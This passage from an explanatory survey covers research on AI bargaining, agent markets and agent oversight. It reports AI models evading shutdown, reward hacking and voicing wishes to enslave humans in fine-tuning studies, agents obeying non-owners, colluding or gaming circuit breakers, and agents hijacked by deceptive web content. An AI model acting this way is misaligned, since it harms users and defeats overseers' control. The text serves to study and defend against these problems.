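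The proof assumes that the commissions never choose an option if another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs. In the division of 100, for example, multiplying the four payoffs at the top left by 10 and adding 40 gives the table of demands for 60 and 40. This change of scale doesn't alter any choice between options, even when the options are gambles.

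Each side's instructions also have to depend on the other's. If Aliceland disarmed alone, Bobbesia could send its army and gain 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume that each side can see the other's instructions and that the commissions are bound by them. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for safe Pareto improvements that need a weaker commitment, one that others can verify afterward.

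Oesterheld has himself pointed out a gap in the argument. The proof shows that the new instruction is better than telling the commissions to play the original game, but not that a parliament should prefer it to every other instruction, such as "always send the army".

### When cheaper conflict leads to larger demands

Everything above assumes that the agents bargain as though a clash were still very damaging. Suppose they respond to the true payoffs instead. Let *q* be the probability that B's agent demands 60. With the original clash, A's agent expects 10*q* + 60(1 − *q*) from demanding 60 and 40*q* + 50(1 − *q*) from settling. These are equal when *q* = 1/4, which gives the only equilibrium in which both agents behave alike. If a clash leaves 30, the first expression becomes 30*q* + 60(1 − *q*), and the two are equal when *q* = 1/2.

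| | Chance that each agent demands 60 | Chance of a clash | Average for each principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly clash | 1/4 | 1/16 | 47.5 |
| Cheaper clash, demands unchanged | 1/4 | 1/16 | 48.75 |
| Cheaper clash, demands adjust | 1/2 | 1/4 | 45 |

The safe Pareto improvement halves the damage from a clash, which is worth 1.25 to each principal if the agents' demands stay the same. If the agents adjust their demands, each principal ends up 2.5 worse off than without the improvement. The gain disappears once clashes become twice as common, which happens when each agent demands 60 about 35 percent of the time.

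This could happen even with perfectly obedient agents, because a principal who expects clashes to do little harm may build a more demanding agent. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, as when people with insurance take more risks. Rivals who foresee this behavior will refuse to take part.

DiGiovanni considers two conditions that might reassure them. Under "participation independence", an agent makes the same demands whether or not its rival joins the scheme. Under "foreknowledge independence", it makes the same demands as it would have if it had known in advance that the rival would not join. An agent that demands 60 percent whether or not the rival joins meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 percent had it known the rival would refuse. Such a failure matters most to rivals outside the scheme, who face the larger demand and the real fight.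 He has not settled whether the second condition is necessary.

The order of events may matter too, especially for surrogate goals, an older version of the same idea designed for threats. A designer gives an agent an extra goal, such as preventing some harmless event, and makes the agent give in to threats against that goal as readily as to threats against what it really values. If the surrogate threat is slightly easier to carry out, a threatener will switch to it. If the threat then fails and is carried out, the harmless event happens instead of suffering. But an agent that fixes its demands before it acquires the surrogate goal can reason that failed threats will soon do it no harm, and so demand more. An agent that acquires the goal first already cares about preventing the harmless event when it sets its demands, so it still has a reason to avoid failed threats.

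Sauerberg and Oesterheld have found a way for agents to respond to their real payoffs without becoming more aggressive. Each player chooses a token that stands for "dare" or "swerve", and the players commit in advance to actions and payments that depend on the pair of tokens chosen. In one example, every original payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5. A clash that gave each player −9 now gives each −2, while an outcome worth 5 and 1 becomes worth 5 and 3. The clash is less harmful, but daring also gains a player less, so neither has a reason to dare more often.

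The additional value in this example comes from an option that neither player would normally choose but that yields a larger total, which the players then share. The division of 100 has no such option, because 60–40 and 40–60 already use the full amount. For games like this, Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the players sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the tokens, which can work in nearly any game where the total payoff is not fixed. In randomly generated games, their methods produced larger and more frequent safe Pareto improvements than earlier methods did. These tests measure how often an improvement is mathematically possible, not whether real negotiators could set one up.

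### Would each side agree?

A scheme that benefits everyone can still fail if the parties prefer different versions of it. One country may insist on a lottery weighted by each side's chance of winning the war, and the other on a coin toss. They then have to bargain over the scheme that was meant to protect them from the consequences of bad bargaining. Researchers call this the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) selection problem.

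DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, offer a partial solution. They study players who act through computer programs that can read each other's code. In their example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and neither principal gains anything. Each assistant may insist on its own principal's favorite slot because it expects the other to yield.

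A renegotiation program adds a second stage. It works out what both sides' original programs would do. If the result is wasteful, and the other program is also set to renegotiate, the two compare proposals for something better. If the proposals match, both programs carry out the improvement; otherwise they keep the original result. The assistants could use this method to fall back on the third slot.

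Each program can announce a whole set of acceptable outcomes to make a match more likely. But a generous fallback may tempt the other side to bargain harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid this by having each program offer only outcomes that leave the other side no better off than if it had fully conceded, so the other side gains nothing by holding out for the fallback.

They prove that under certain conditions each player is willing to make such an offer, and that each then gets at least the lowest payoff it would receive in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither side can gain without the other losing. In the division of 100, this minimum is 40, so two demands for 60 would leave each principal with at least 40, compared with 10 after a fight. The method prevents the worst outcomes, but it can't guarantee more than this minimum, so much of the ordinary bargaining remains unresolved.

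The conditions are demanding. Players must know all the payoffs, read each other's programs perfectly, commit at the same time, and believe that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The last condition may fail if agents judge each other by crude signs, for example by demanding more from any rival known to use safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni also reports a flaw in the published algorithm: it makes its fallback offer even to a rival that bargains more aggressively because of that offer. He thinks a conditional offer would fix this but has not confirmed it formally.

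Even a successful scheme protects only the parties to the bargain, and it may not bring peace. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50 percent share, and the other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. After renegotiation, both AIs still try to seize control, but without the device. That is better for both AIs and for everyone the device would have killed, but people caught in the struggle would still be in danger.

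### How AIs could lose the option

DiGiovanni argues that even capable AIs may not adopt safe Pareto improvements, despite their usefulness, because early AIs or the people in charge of them could rule them out before anyone understands them. An AI might hurriedly commit itself to a demand that allows no renegotiation, or bargain in a way that gives others no reason to agree to such an improvement.

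A sensible safety rule could have the same effect. If a developer forbade its AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AIs then killed the humans, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans. But other safety researchers would want to examine an exception that lets an AI alter its own values without supervision, and he claims only that the added risk would be small.

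Promoting these schemes could also backfire. Training AIs to compromise more readily might let others exploit them, and training them to be firmer might cause more clashes. DiGiovanni therefore wants to correct narrow mistakes, such as committing irreversibly without considering alternatives, and leave general bargaining behavior unchanged. He also worries that researchers who misunderstand agents' incentives might weaken the case for joining such a scheme.

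The center has become more cautious about what to ask of companies. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) described work on draft policies for AI companies and a plan to turn them into concrete requests. At a workshop in February 2026, outside researchers stressed the need for clearer concepts and for tests of obviously bad behavior in models. The April agenda mainly asks companies to keep the option of safe Pareto improvements open where this takes little effort. DiGiovanni has since published a brief report on whether current models will make commitments that rule out such improvements. The models tested are very different from the AIs he is concerned about, and he concedes that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts.

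### From bargaining to the character of models

While this theory was developing, most of the center's research moved to how language models acquire personas (consistent characters with their own traits and preferences). Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor research director. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* (February 2025), Taylor and Cook wanted the center to become known for one line of experiments on language models, partly so that it could work with AI companies and other safety researchers. The center chose personas after also considering how models behave in long interactions with other agents and how AI could assist with strategy research. Taylor left in August 2025, and Niels Warncke took charge of the experiments.

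Warncke had already worked on one of the best-known results in this area, *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, such as by claiming that AI should enslave humans. A later version in *Nature* reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases. Models trained on the same kind of code did not show this broader misbehavior when the user in the training examples asked for it for a computer security class. This suggests that the models had learned something about the character of an assistant that would secretly write such code, and not just a bad coding habit.

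Harmless training material can have a similar effect. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on more than a thousand examples of cheating on small tasks such as writing poetry. One of the models, GPT-4.1, then fantasised about establishing a dictatorship and tried to evade shutdown. The researchers call their evidence preliminary because the tasks were simple and developers usually see such cheating with a different training method.

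Inoculation prompting is the center's best-known remedy. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on examples with an added instruction that explicitly asked for the unwanted trait, then tested the model without that instruction. In a toy version, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, and the instruction told the model to speak Spanish. When tested without the instruction, the model still used capitals but answered in English. The researchers propose that the instruction makes the unwanted trait unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character. They also reduced emergent misalignment this way. Later work at the center found that prompts resembling the training instruction can still bring out the unwanted trait, and that the method can weaken a wanted trait under ordinary prompts.

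The center's research on spite is closer to its original concern. Its staff investigated whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, makes a model spiteful in other situations. This is plausible because in such a game, an agent that wants to help itself and an agent that wants to hurt its opponent choose the same moves, so training rewards both equally. The work was unpublished when the center described it in its 2025 review, and the center's list of publications for 2025 and 2026 contains no paper reporting a result.

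The Center on Long-Term Risk names spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness as the traits its persona researchers most want to understand. These traits matter for conflict because safe Pareto improvements help only agents that dislike conflict. In the division of 100, a spiteful agent might subtract *s* times the other side's gain from its own. If the other side demands 60, the agent scores 40 − 60*s* by settling and 10 − 10*s* by fighting, so it prefers to fight once *s* exceeds 0.6. Raising the value of a clash from 10 each to 30 each changes its score by 20 − 20*s*. If *s* is greater than 1, its score falls, and the agent will reject the less destructive clash because it spares the other side.

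Taylor and Cook suggested a further link in their 2025 plans. In long exchanges, agents may lead one another far from the situations their safety training covered, and reveal personas that would not appear in a short conversation. Both links are plausible, but the persona papers so far mainly test how a single model answers prompts. None of those the center lists for 2025 and 2026 is about bargaining between agents, so it is still unknown whether a model that gives malicious answers to a user would also be a more dangerous negotiator.

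The Center on Long-Term Risk lists 15 publications for 2026, of which nine concern personas and six concern safe Pareto improvements. All six of the latter are agendas, guides or discussion posts. The center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that six of its eight summer fellows worked on personas, one on safe Pareto improvements and one on general strategy for reducing s-risks. Staff had decided to narrow the persona research to malevolent characters. This brings the research closer to the center's purpose, but it still concerns the character of one model at a time.

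In the same update, the center attributes slow progress on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) to "very limited capacity". To find more researchers, it scheduled a four-week online course for August 2026, with DiGiovanni holding office hours, and planned to hire for research roles. DiGiovanni has since published "2027 SPI agenda plans", though he expects that advice from other experts may change the priorities.

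## Google DeepMind: agent markets and general intelligence spread over many agents

A team at Google DeepMind worries about huge numbers of ordinary agents trading with one another faster than people can follow, whereas the Center on Long-Term Risk worries about a few very powerful AIs that bargain badly. The DeepMind team also argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, could first appear across many such agents rather than in a single system. It hopes to make both developments safer by designing the markets where agents trade.

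The program rests on four papers from 2025 and 2026. All four propose frameworks, and none reports an experiment of its own. Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero co-wrote all four, so the papers' agreement with one another is not independent evidence that their shared view is right.

### A market nobody planned

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. In programming, a sandbox is a closed space for running untrusted software, and the team wants to keep agent trading inside something similar.

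"Virtual Agent Economies" classifies economies of AI agents by origin and permeability. An economy is intentional if somebody designs it, and emergent if it grows out of many separate decisions to deploy agents. It is permeable to the extent that it and the human economy affect each other.

| | Impermeable | Permeable |
|---|---|---|
| **Intentional** | A sealed test market for experiments | A market whose agents reach the real economy through monitored gateways |
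| **Emergent** | Agents trade mostly with each other because dealing with people is awkward | Agents simply take part in the existing economy |

"Virtual Agent Economies" predicts that, unless somebody changes course, the economy of AI agents will be emergent (not deliberately designed) and permeable (open to the human economy). Companies are already deploying agents, and shared standards such as the Agent2Agent protocol let agents from different developers work together. Each company connects its agents to the real economy because the agents earn money there. Separating the two economies would take joint action, since no single actor controls how permeable the whole agent economy is. If one bank sent its agents' trades through a slow, monitored gateway, it would lose business to banks that didn't, and the agent economy would stay almost as open as before.

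In an open economy, a flash crash among agents could destroy people's savings. Agents could also widen inequality more gradually. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments by Zhu and colleagues (2025) in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. People might respond by having their assistants negotiate more and more often, which Tomašev's team calls high-frequency negotiation. Small advantages could then add up. For example, an agent that gains 0.1 percent on its funds each round and reinvests the gain has about 2.7 times as much after 1,000 rounds.

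One way to contain these dangers is to give agents their own currency and to supervise its exchange for ordinary money. The team accepts that the agent economy can only be partly separate from the human one, because a completely isolated agent economy would be useless.

### Equal credits, unequal agents

A separate currency also makes it possible to give every user the same number of credits at the start. Tomašev and colleagues borrow this idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed an auction as a model of fair distribution. The users' agents would bid these credits for shared resources such as computing power, datasets or priority in a queue. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test" if no user would prefer another user's resources and unspent credits to their own.

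Suppose Ana and Ben each have an assistant and 100 credits, and a shared computer has one fast slot and one slow slot. The fast slot is worth 90 credits to Ana and 60 to Ben. The slow slot is worth 30 to Ana and 40 to Ben. The assistants bid for the fast slot, and the loser gets the slow one free. Ben's assistant should stop bidding at 20 credits, because the fast slot is worth only 20 more to him than the slow one. Ana's assistant would bid up to 60. Ana therefore gets the fast slot for 20 and keeps 80 credits, while Ben gets the slow slot and keeps all 100.

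| | Value of Ana's slot and credits | Value of Ben's slot and credits |
|---|---|---|
| **To Ana** | 90 + 80 = 170 | 30 + 100 = 130 |
| **To Ben** | 60 + 80 = 140 | 40 + 100 = 140 |

Neither prefers what the other has, so the result passes. The equal start matters because, with only 15 credits, Ana would have lost the fast slot to Ben, even though it makes three times as much difference to her as to him.

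If Ben instead has a weaker assistant that wrongly values the fast slot at 45 for him, it stops bidding at 5, and Ana wins the slot with 95 credits left. Ben would value Ana's share at 155 and his own at 140, so the result fails the envy test. But his assistant, relying on its wrong estimate, values both shares at 140 and detects no problem. This is awkward for the proposal, because Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents might apply the test for their users.

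A stronger assistant can skew the result even when everyone judges correctly. Suppose Ben's new assistant gets twice as much done in any slot, which makes the fast slot worth 120 to him and the slow slot worth 80. It now bids up to 40. Ana still wins, but she pays 40 instead of 20, and the value of her share falls from 170 to 150. Ben's rises from 140 to 180. The result still passes the envy test because neither would swap shares. Ana might well prefer Ben's assistant, but the test doesn't count that because the assistants aren't part of the auction.

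The team acknowledges that capable agents may bid more cleverly or make better use of what they win, and that the auction leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one. The scheme also needs a way to prove that each account belongs to a different person, because someone with two accounts would get 200 credits.

### Paying agents to pursue a public goal

Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a "mission economy" from the economist Mariana Mazzucato. In it, the market rewards progress toward a goal that society has chosen, whereas auctions serve whatever users want. A contract would release agent currency once it had verified a result. If the agent that delivered the result had relied on three others, they would receive part of the credit. The team conjectures that agents may be easier to coordinate this way than people, whose motives are more complicated.

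Mission-oriented policy has a mixed record among humans. The team summarizes criticisms by Kirchherr and colleagues (2023), who object that it oversimplifies contested problems, relies on top-down government, consults too few groups, picks winners in advance and causes side effects. Agents could make the side effects worse, because they will pursue whatever the contract measures. For example, agents paid to cut the electricity a university buys from the grid could meet the target by running the diesel generators.

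### General intelligence in pieces

The team's second major paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), argues that AGI may first appear in an agent market, as a "patchwork" of agents that each lack general intelligence. In the paper's example, a group of agents produces a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent searches for news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse trends, and a coordinating agent assigns the work and combines the results.

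Their first reason for expecting a patchwork is that AI skills are uneven. A model may solve a doctoral-level problem and then fail an easy one. Developers also add tools and instructions that make an agent better at one job and often worse at others. A network can send each task to whichever agent does it best, and it can get around limits on how much text one model can handle at once.

The second reason is that the most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and this demand supports many specialized models. Agents also coordinate more easily than people. They exchange information quickly, they may be copies of the same model, and one coordinator can manage all of them without layers of managers.

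The timing would depend on how hard it is to connect agents. The network will remain sparse if connecting them stays hard, but it could grow faster than its safeguards if common standards make connecting them very easy. A better coordinating program could also suddenly improve the whole network.

People might not notice a patchwork AGI at first, because no company would build and release it as a single system that could be tested beforehand. Tomašev and colleagues would look for groups of agents that routinely solve problems in many fields that none of them can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. A network that includes people would still count as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if agents set the objectives and hired the people for narrow jobs.

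### Passing work down a chain

Such a network depends on agents delegating parts of a task to other agents, which may divide them again. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that whoever delegates a task must settle who has authority, who is responsible for the outcome and how to check it. Current systems mostly rely on simple rules of thumb.

They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from studies of organisations, where it means the range of orders that employees carry out without thinking. A current model complies with nearly any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so its zone is wide. In a long chain, each agent may therefore pass on a slightly distorted request. If each handover preserves the user's intention 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the intention survives ten handovers only about 60 percent of the time. They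 propose building agents that question an ambiguous request, or ask a human, even when the request breaks no rule.

They also propose "contract-first decomposition", in which an agent may delegate a task only if somebody can verify the result. If nobody can, the agent splits the task into smaller pieces until each one can be checked, for example by a software test or a mathematical proof. A contract then sets the payment, the check and the penalty for each piece.

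This should catch a lot of poor work, but it is less useful against bad intentions. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues described earlier, an attacker divided a malicious task so that the capable model saw only innocent-looking steps. Each step could pass its check even though the whole task was harmful. Short, predictable, unimportant tasks are also exempt, because checking them would take more effort than it is worth. That makes sense for any one task, but a network of agents could complete a large project through thousands of exempt tasks.

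The technology news site The Decoder highlights the paper's warning about a "moral crumple zone", in which a company places people in the chain to take the blame for outcomes they can't control. It also reports that the team found that none of three existing agent protocols fully meets the framework's requirements.

### Four layers of defence

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes four layers of protection: rules built into the market, minimum standards for each agent, active monitoring, and outside regulation. The team does not expect any single measure to be enough.

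Many of the market rules work through prices. An agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates makes other agents' searches slower and less accurate, so it would pay a fee that rises with the amount of duplication. A tiny charge on each message would discourage agents from bombarding others with offers or probing them for weaknesses. At a tenth of a cent per message, a purchase that takes 20 messages costs two cents more, while a million probes cost $1,000.

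Competition can also discourage safety, because careful checks make an agent slower and more expensive, and customers may choose a less careful one. Tomašev and colleagues want the market to issue safety certificates that let careful agents charge more. Buyers will pay extra only if they trust the certificates and bear some of the losses when an agent fails.

To make agents auditable, each would have an identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity, and a tamper-proof ledger would record its actions and the main reasons for its decisions. After an accident, investigators could trace the harm back through the chain and stop the agent that caused it. Owners who expect investigators to find them also have a reason to supervise their agents. Records help less when no agent has done anything wrong, as with the two purchasing agents that both padded their orders.

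Reputation limits harm by controlling access. Agents with a good record could take on sensitive work, and the market would quickly block those that had breached trust. Before a high-stakes task, an agent would also deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found it malicious or negligent. Suppose an agent gains 30 by cheating, keeps the gain even if caught, and has a one in five chance of being caught. Cheating becomes unprofitable once the bond exceeds 150. If the overseer caught every cheat, a bond just above 30 would be enough. Poor detection therefore requires large bonds, which could shut out small, honest operators.

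Agents might inflate each other's reputations or fix prices, so monitors would search the records for circular trades and other suspicious patterns. Tacit collusion is harder to find, because pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages.

Circuit breakers would work in stages. The market might first raise charges for a few hyperactive agents, then limit how often they act, and pause all non-essential activity only in an emergency. Agents could learn to stay just below a fixed threshold, so the team would keep some triggers secret and change them over time.

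The market rule aimed most directly at patchwork AGI is a set of internal barriers. For instance, an agent that runs code could not directly call one with access to sensitive data. It would have to go through a slow, monitored gateway, which makes it harder for separate skills to combine unnoticed. The same barriers would obstruct much of the cooperation that makes the market valuable.

The second layer requires agents to pass safety tests before they enter the market. They would have to resist manipulation, run inside their own containers and stop on command. Stopping is harder in a network because an agent may already have handed parts of its task to other agents, which will keep working unless somebody has tracked them.

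For the third layer, *Virtual Agent Economies* describes how machines and people could share the monitoring. AI overseers would watch transactions in real time, a second automated system could freeze suspicious accounts and gather evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. The operators would also hire attackers to keep testing the market for weaknesses.

The fourth layer would be regulation. Courts could treat a group of agents as one legal entity, much as they treat a corporation, and insurers could charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them. Governments could limit how much computing power any agent, owner or group accumulates, so that no collective becomes strong enough to resist control.

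The strength of this arrangement depends on whether the layers fail independently. If each of the four misses 10 percent of dangerous events, one event in 10,000 gets through when the misses are independent, and one in ten gets through when all four miss the same events. Many of the proposed monitors and judges are AI systems that may run on the same few models as the agents they watch, so the one-in-ten case deserves at least as much attention as the other.

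### Traps, and the evidence so far

Even a well-designed market can fail if agents act on bad information. *AI Agent Traps*, by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, covers online content that people create to deceive or hijack visiting agents. It classifies these traps by target: an agent's perception, reasoning, memory or actions, the dynamics of a group of agents, or the human who supervises the agent.

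Traps that target groups of agents add the most to the program. For example, an attacker could set off a sell-off by publishing a fake financial report, without taking over any trading agent. Agents built on similar models may all respond by selling, and the falling price then gives other agents a reason to sell. Each agent could still pass a test of whether it reacts sensibly to news.

The paper also shows a drawback of one of the team's own proposals. If agents have to identify themselves when they visit a website, its owner can show them different content from what people see, so an identifier that helps investigators could also help an attacker.

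The evidence for these traps varies by type. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* quotes Franklin as saying that the attacks "aren't theoretical" and that every type has a documented demonstration. The paper, however, describes traps for groups and for human supervisors as a "more theoretical" danger that its authors expect to grow with agent economies. It also cites an experiment by Cui and Du (2025), in which fake agents posing as independent voices pushed a group toward a wrong answer.

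There is less evidence for the defences than for the dangers. *Virtual Agent Economies* cites early work by Elokda and colleagues (2024), which suggests that repeated auctions between pairs of agents can work well if the agents consider how a concession now will affect them later. This result supports one mechanism under favourable conditions, but it doesn't show that a large market would stay fair when some agents are much more capable than others.

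*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira) describes a more realistic study of agents in general. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with autonomous agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and the ability to run commands on a computer. Some tried to make the agents misbehave. The study documents eleven failures, including agents that obeyed people who were not their owners. These failures support the team's demand for verified identities and strict permissions, but the study did not test whether these measures would have prevented them.

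Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with small trials, such as managing a campus electricity grid, a city's delivery vehicles or the water supply of a farming district. Real experiments would be especially valuable because researchers lack tools to predict and measure sudden changes in the behavior of large groups of agents, as Google DeepMind acknowledges in its funding announcement, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026).

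### Would a patchwork come first?

The patchwork hypothesis was more persuasive when single systems were weaker. *Distributional AGI Safety* cites their limits, putting the time horizon of most models on software tasks below three hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026), the research nonprofit METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. As single systems manage longer tasks, fewer tasks need a network, although success at software does not amount to general intelligence and single models may stay uneven. A single agent with a search tool and the ability to run code can already do every job in the team's financial report example.

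The argument from cost has a different weakness. Suppose a company has 90 routine tasks and 10 hard ones, and pays $1 per task for the best model or 10 cents for a specialist that can do only the routine work. Using the best model for everything costs $100 and using a mixture costs $19, so the company will choose the mixture. But the best model could have done all 100 tasks by itself, so the saving explains why many kinds of agent will exist but is little evidence of where general intelligence will appear first.

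Tomašev and colleagues can reply that stronger models also improve a network, because it can include each new model a company releases, along with tools and data that the model lacks. This is a good reply if agents work well together, but in CooperBench, the test described earlier, cooperating agents did worse than one agent with the same workload. That result suggests that a network containing the best model can still perform worse than the model alone.

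The team also replies more broadly that its proposals would be useful either way, since even fully general systems would have to deal with one another. That seems right, so the case for safer agent markets doesn't depend on the patchwork hypothesis. But if a single general system comes first, most of the urgent work will be in the second layer, the safety of individual agents, which the paper covers only briefly because other researchers already study it.

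### Keeping a profitable sandbox closed

Tomašev and colleagues write that an agent market is valuable because it affects the outside world, but that every channel to the outside can also let harm escape. To address this "leakage problem", they favour a partly open market with a limited number of monitored gateways, where humans approve important actions.

Human approval could quickly become a bottleneck. If a market had one million agents that each took 100 actions a day, and 1 percent of those actions needed approval, people would have to review a million actions a day. At one minute each, that would require about 2,080 reviewers working eight hours a day. The operator could hire them, but it would save money by lowering the share of actions that need approval to 0.1 percent, and its customers would welcome the faster service. The team also warns that a capable group of agents might deliberately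 overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers.

Competition between markets adds to the pressure to open them to the outside economy, because an operator with looser controls can offer faster and more profitable trade than stricter rivals. A separate currency would not stop this for long if people could buy and sell it privately. Players of online games have traded game money for real money even where the rules forbid it.

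The team recommends international standards and legal penalties, which could change these incentives. Both are easiest to imagine in fields such as banking, where regulators already license firms. A closed trial on a campus grid also looks feasible, because one institution owns the grid and gains little by opening it. But the team expects a global market that many companies profit from, and neither example shows how to close such a market once it exists.

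### Who would run it?

The team argues that a network could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can watch what agents send each other, while the reasoning inside one large model is hard to interpret. Overseers have this advantage only if they can see the records and stop the agents, and the papers are inconsistent about who should be able to do so.

*Virtual Agent Economies* favours identifiers that agents or their owners control without a central authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* also prefers decentralised market hubs, arguing that central registries of agents and their skills are unlikely to scale. But *Distributional AGI Safety* requires a central directory that ties each agent to its legal owner. A central operator could block a dangerous agent everywhere at once, but it would also be a single target for anyone who wanted to control the market.

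Tomašev and colleagues call this danger capture. Powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could disable the safeguards or turn them against others. Secret triggers and hidden monitoring make capture more serious, because ordinary participants would struggle to tell whether the operator was applying the rules fairly. The team says the governors must remain accountable, but leaves open how to ensure this.

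Technology companies are the most obvious candidates to run an agent market, since they already build the protocols and host many of the agents. Google, for example, created the Agent2Agent protocol, and Google Cloud has recommended *Intelligent AI Delegation* to its business customers as a guide to the "agentic web". A company like Google has the technical ability to run such a market, but it would also be setting rules for its competitors' agents.

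The team's main alternative is to have governments license private auditors and insurers, which would compete to certify agents. This would spread power more widely, but it would also give auditors a reason to be lenient if developers can choose their auditors. A public authority would still have to check the auditors and withdraw licences from bad ones.

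## Governance institutes: identifying agents and seeing what they do

The fees, bonds and reputation scores that Google DeepMind proposed all depend on knowing which agent did what, and on whose behalf. Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, took up that problem before DeepMind published its proposals. He starts from the premise that nobody can assign responsibility for an agent they cannot identify or observe.

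In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues define "visibility" as information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how. They point out that people already rely on such information when they delegate to other people. For example, employers review their employees' work, and shareholders read audits of the managers they appoint. Testing an agent before release can't provide this information, because users later give the agent new tools and instructions. Some harms also show up only across many cases. If hundreds of companies let agents choose whom to hire, a bias might be too small to notice in any one company's records.

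As in the other programs, much of this work is by the same people. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, co-wrote both of Chan's 2024 papers on the subject, as well as two surveys of deployed agents and an analysis of European law. Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation also co-wrote both 2024 papers.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues assess three measures. The deployer, the company that runs an agent for its users, would do most of the work of implementing them because it can already see everything the agent receives and sends.

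An agent identifier is a label on what an agent produces. It could be a watermark on an image or a line of text in the header of a booking request. The simplest kind shows only that some agent was involved, while a more specific one points to a particular agent. The deployer could attach an "agent card" with details such as safety test results, the tools the agent can use or the name of its user.

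In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's behavior as it happens and can step in. It works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on sending out confidential files. Chan and colleagues also propose flagging an agent that gains unusual influence, for example by creating many sub-agents, and pausing it until the deployer confirms that the user approves. This monitoring needs no lasting record, which matters to business customers who don't want a deployer to store their data.

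Monitoring a group of agents is harder than monitoring one. Suppose two sellers use pricing agents from different deployers, and both agents raise their prices on the same day. Each deployer sees only one price rise, which does not look unusual. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests matching price movements as a possible sign of collusion, but someone would have to combine the two deployers' data to see the match. Prices would also rise together if a shared supplier became more expensive, even without collusion.

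Activity logs record what an agent received and did so that investigators can reconstruct it later. Kolt notes in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that agents have an advantage over human employees here, because developers can build them to record their actions automatically. It is hard to decide how long to keep the logs, because some harms appear long after an agent has stopped running, but deployers attract customers by promising to delete data quickly. When Chan and colleagues wrote, Google's "no-logging" option still kept logs for 72 hours.

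All three measures are less effective if users run agents on their own computers or build them from parts supplied by several deployers, because no deployer sees the whole agent.

| Measure | Who would hold the data | What changes when users run their own agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | The deployer, and whoever deals with the agent | The user may attach no identifier, or a false one |
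| Real-time monitoring | The deployer, and each online service for its own traffic | Each service sees only its own dealings with the agent |
| Activity log | The deployer, and each online service for its own traffic | Only the user has a full log, and the user can delete it |

Chan and colleagues suggest two alternatives for cases where there is no deployer. Companies that rent out computing power could spot very large groups of agents and ask the customer for proof of safeguards. This would miss a fraudster running a handful of agents on a home computer. Online services could also refuse agents that carry no identifier, although an agent can get round this by using a website as a human would.

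### An ID for each running agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) works out the first measure in detail. Its main design choice is to attach an ID to an instance, meaning one running copy of a system with its own user and history. For a chatbot, an instance is roughly one chat session. The paper compares this ID to an aircraft's tail number, which, unlike the model name "Boeing 747", lets people look up the maintenance history of one plane.

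Distinguishing an instance from its model matters because two instances of the same model can behave very differently. One may have a careless user, and another may have read a web page with hidden instructions that hijacked it. A service that could identify only the model would have to block every instance or none.

An ID consists of an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string, which could combine a code for the system with one for the instance. The attributes are any other useful information, included in the ID or linked from it. Chan and colleagues tentatively recommend three attributes: a system card (the developer's description of the system and its tests), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. They leave the user's name out of the basic version and think it may be appropriate only where the stakes are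 high.

Deployers would normally issue the IDs. This is easy when a user clicks "new chat", but other cases require a decision. If a user reloads an old session, Chan and colleagues would keep its ID because its history still helps explain its behavior. If a user asks for a different answer and then continues from both versions, each branch should get its own ID with a link to the original session.

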